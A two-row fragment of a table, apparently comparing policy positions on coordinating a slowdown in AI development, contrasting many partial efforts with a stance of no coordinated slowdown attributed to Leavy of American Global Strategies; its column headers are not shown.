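| Many partial efforts (*The coordination gap*) | No need to settle this first | Willing ones will, and others may join later | Partly, if sensitive information stays protected | Yes, and it can grow |
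| No coordinated slowdown (Leavy, American Global Strategies) | It is too valuable to spend | No | Beside the point without an agreement | No, it helps China |
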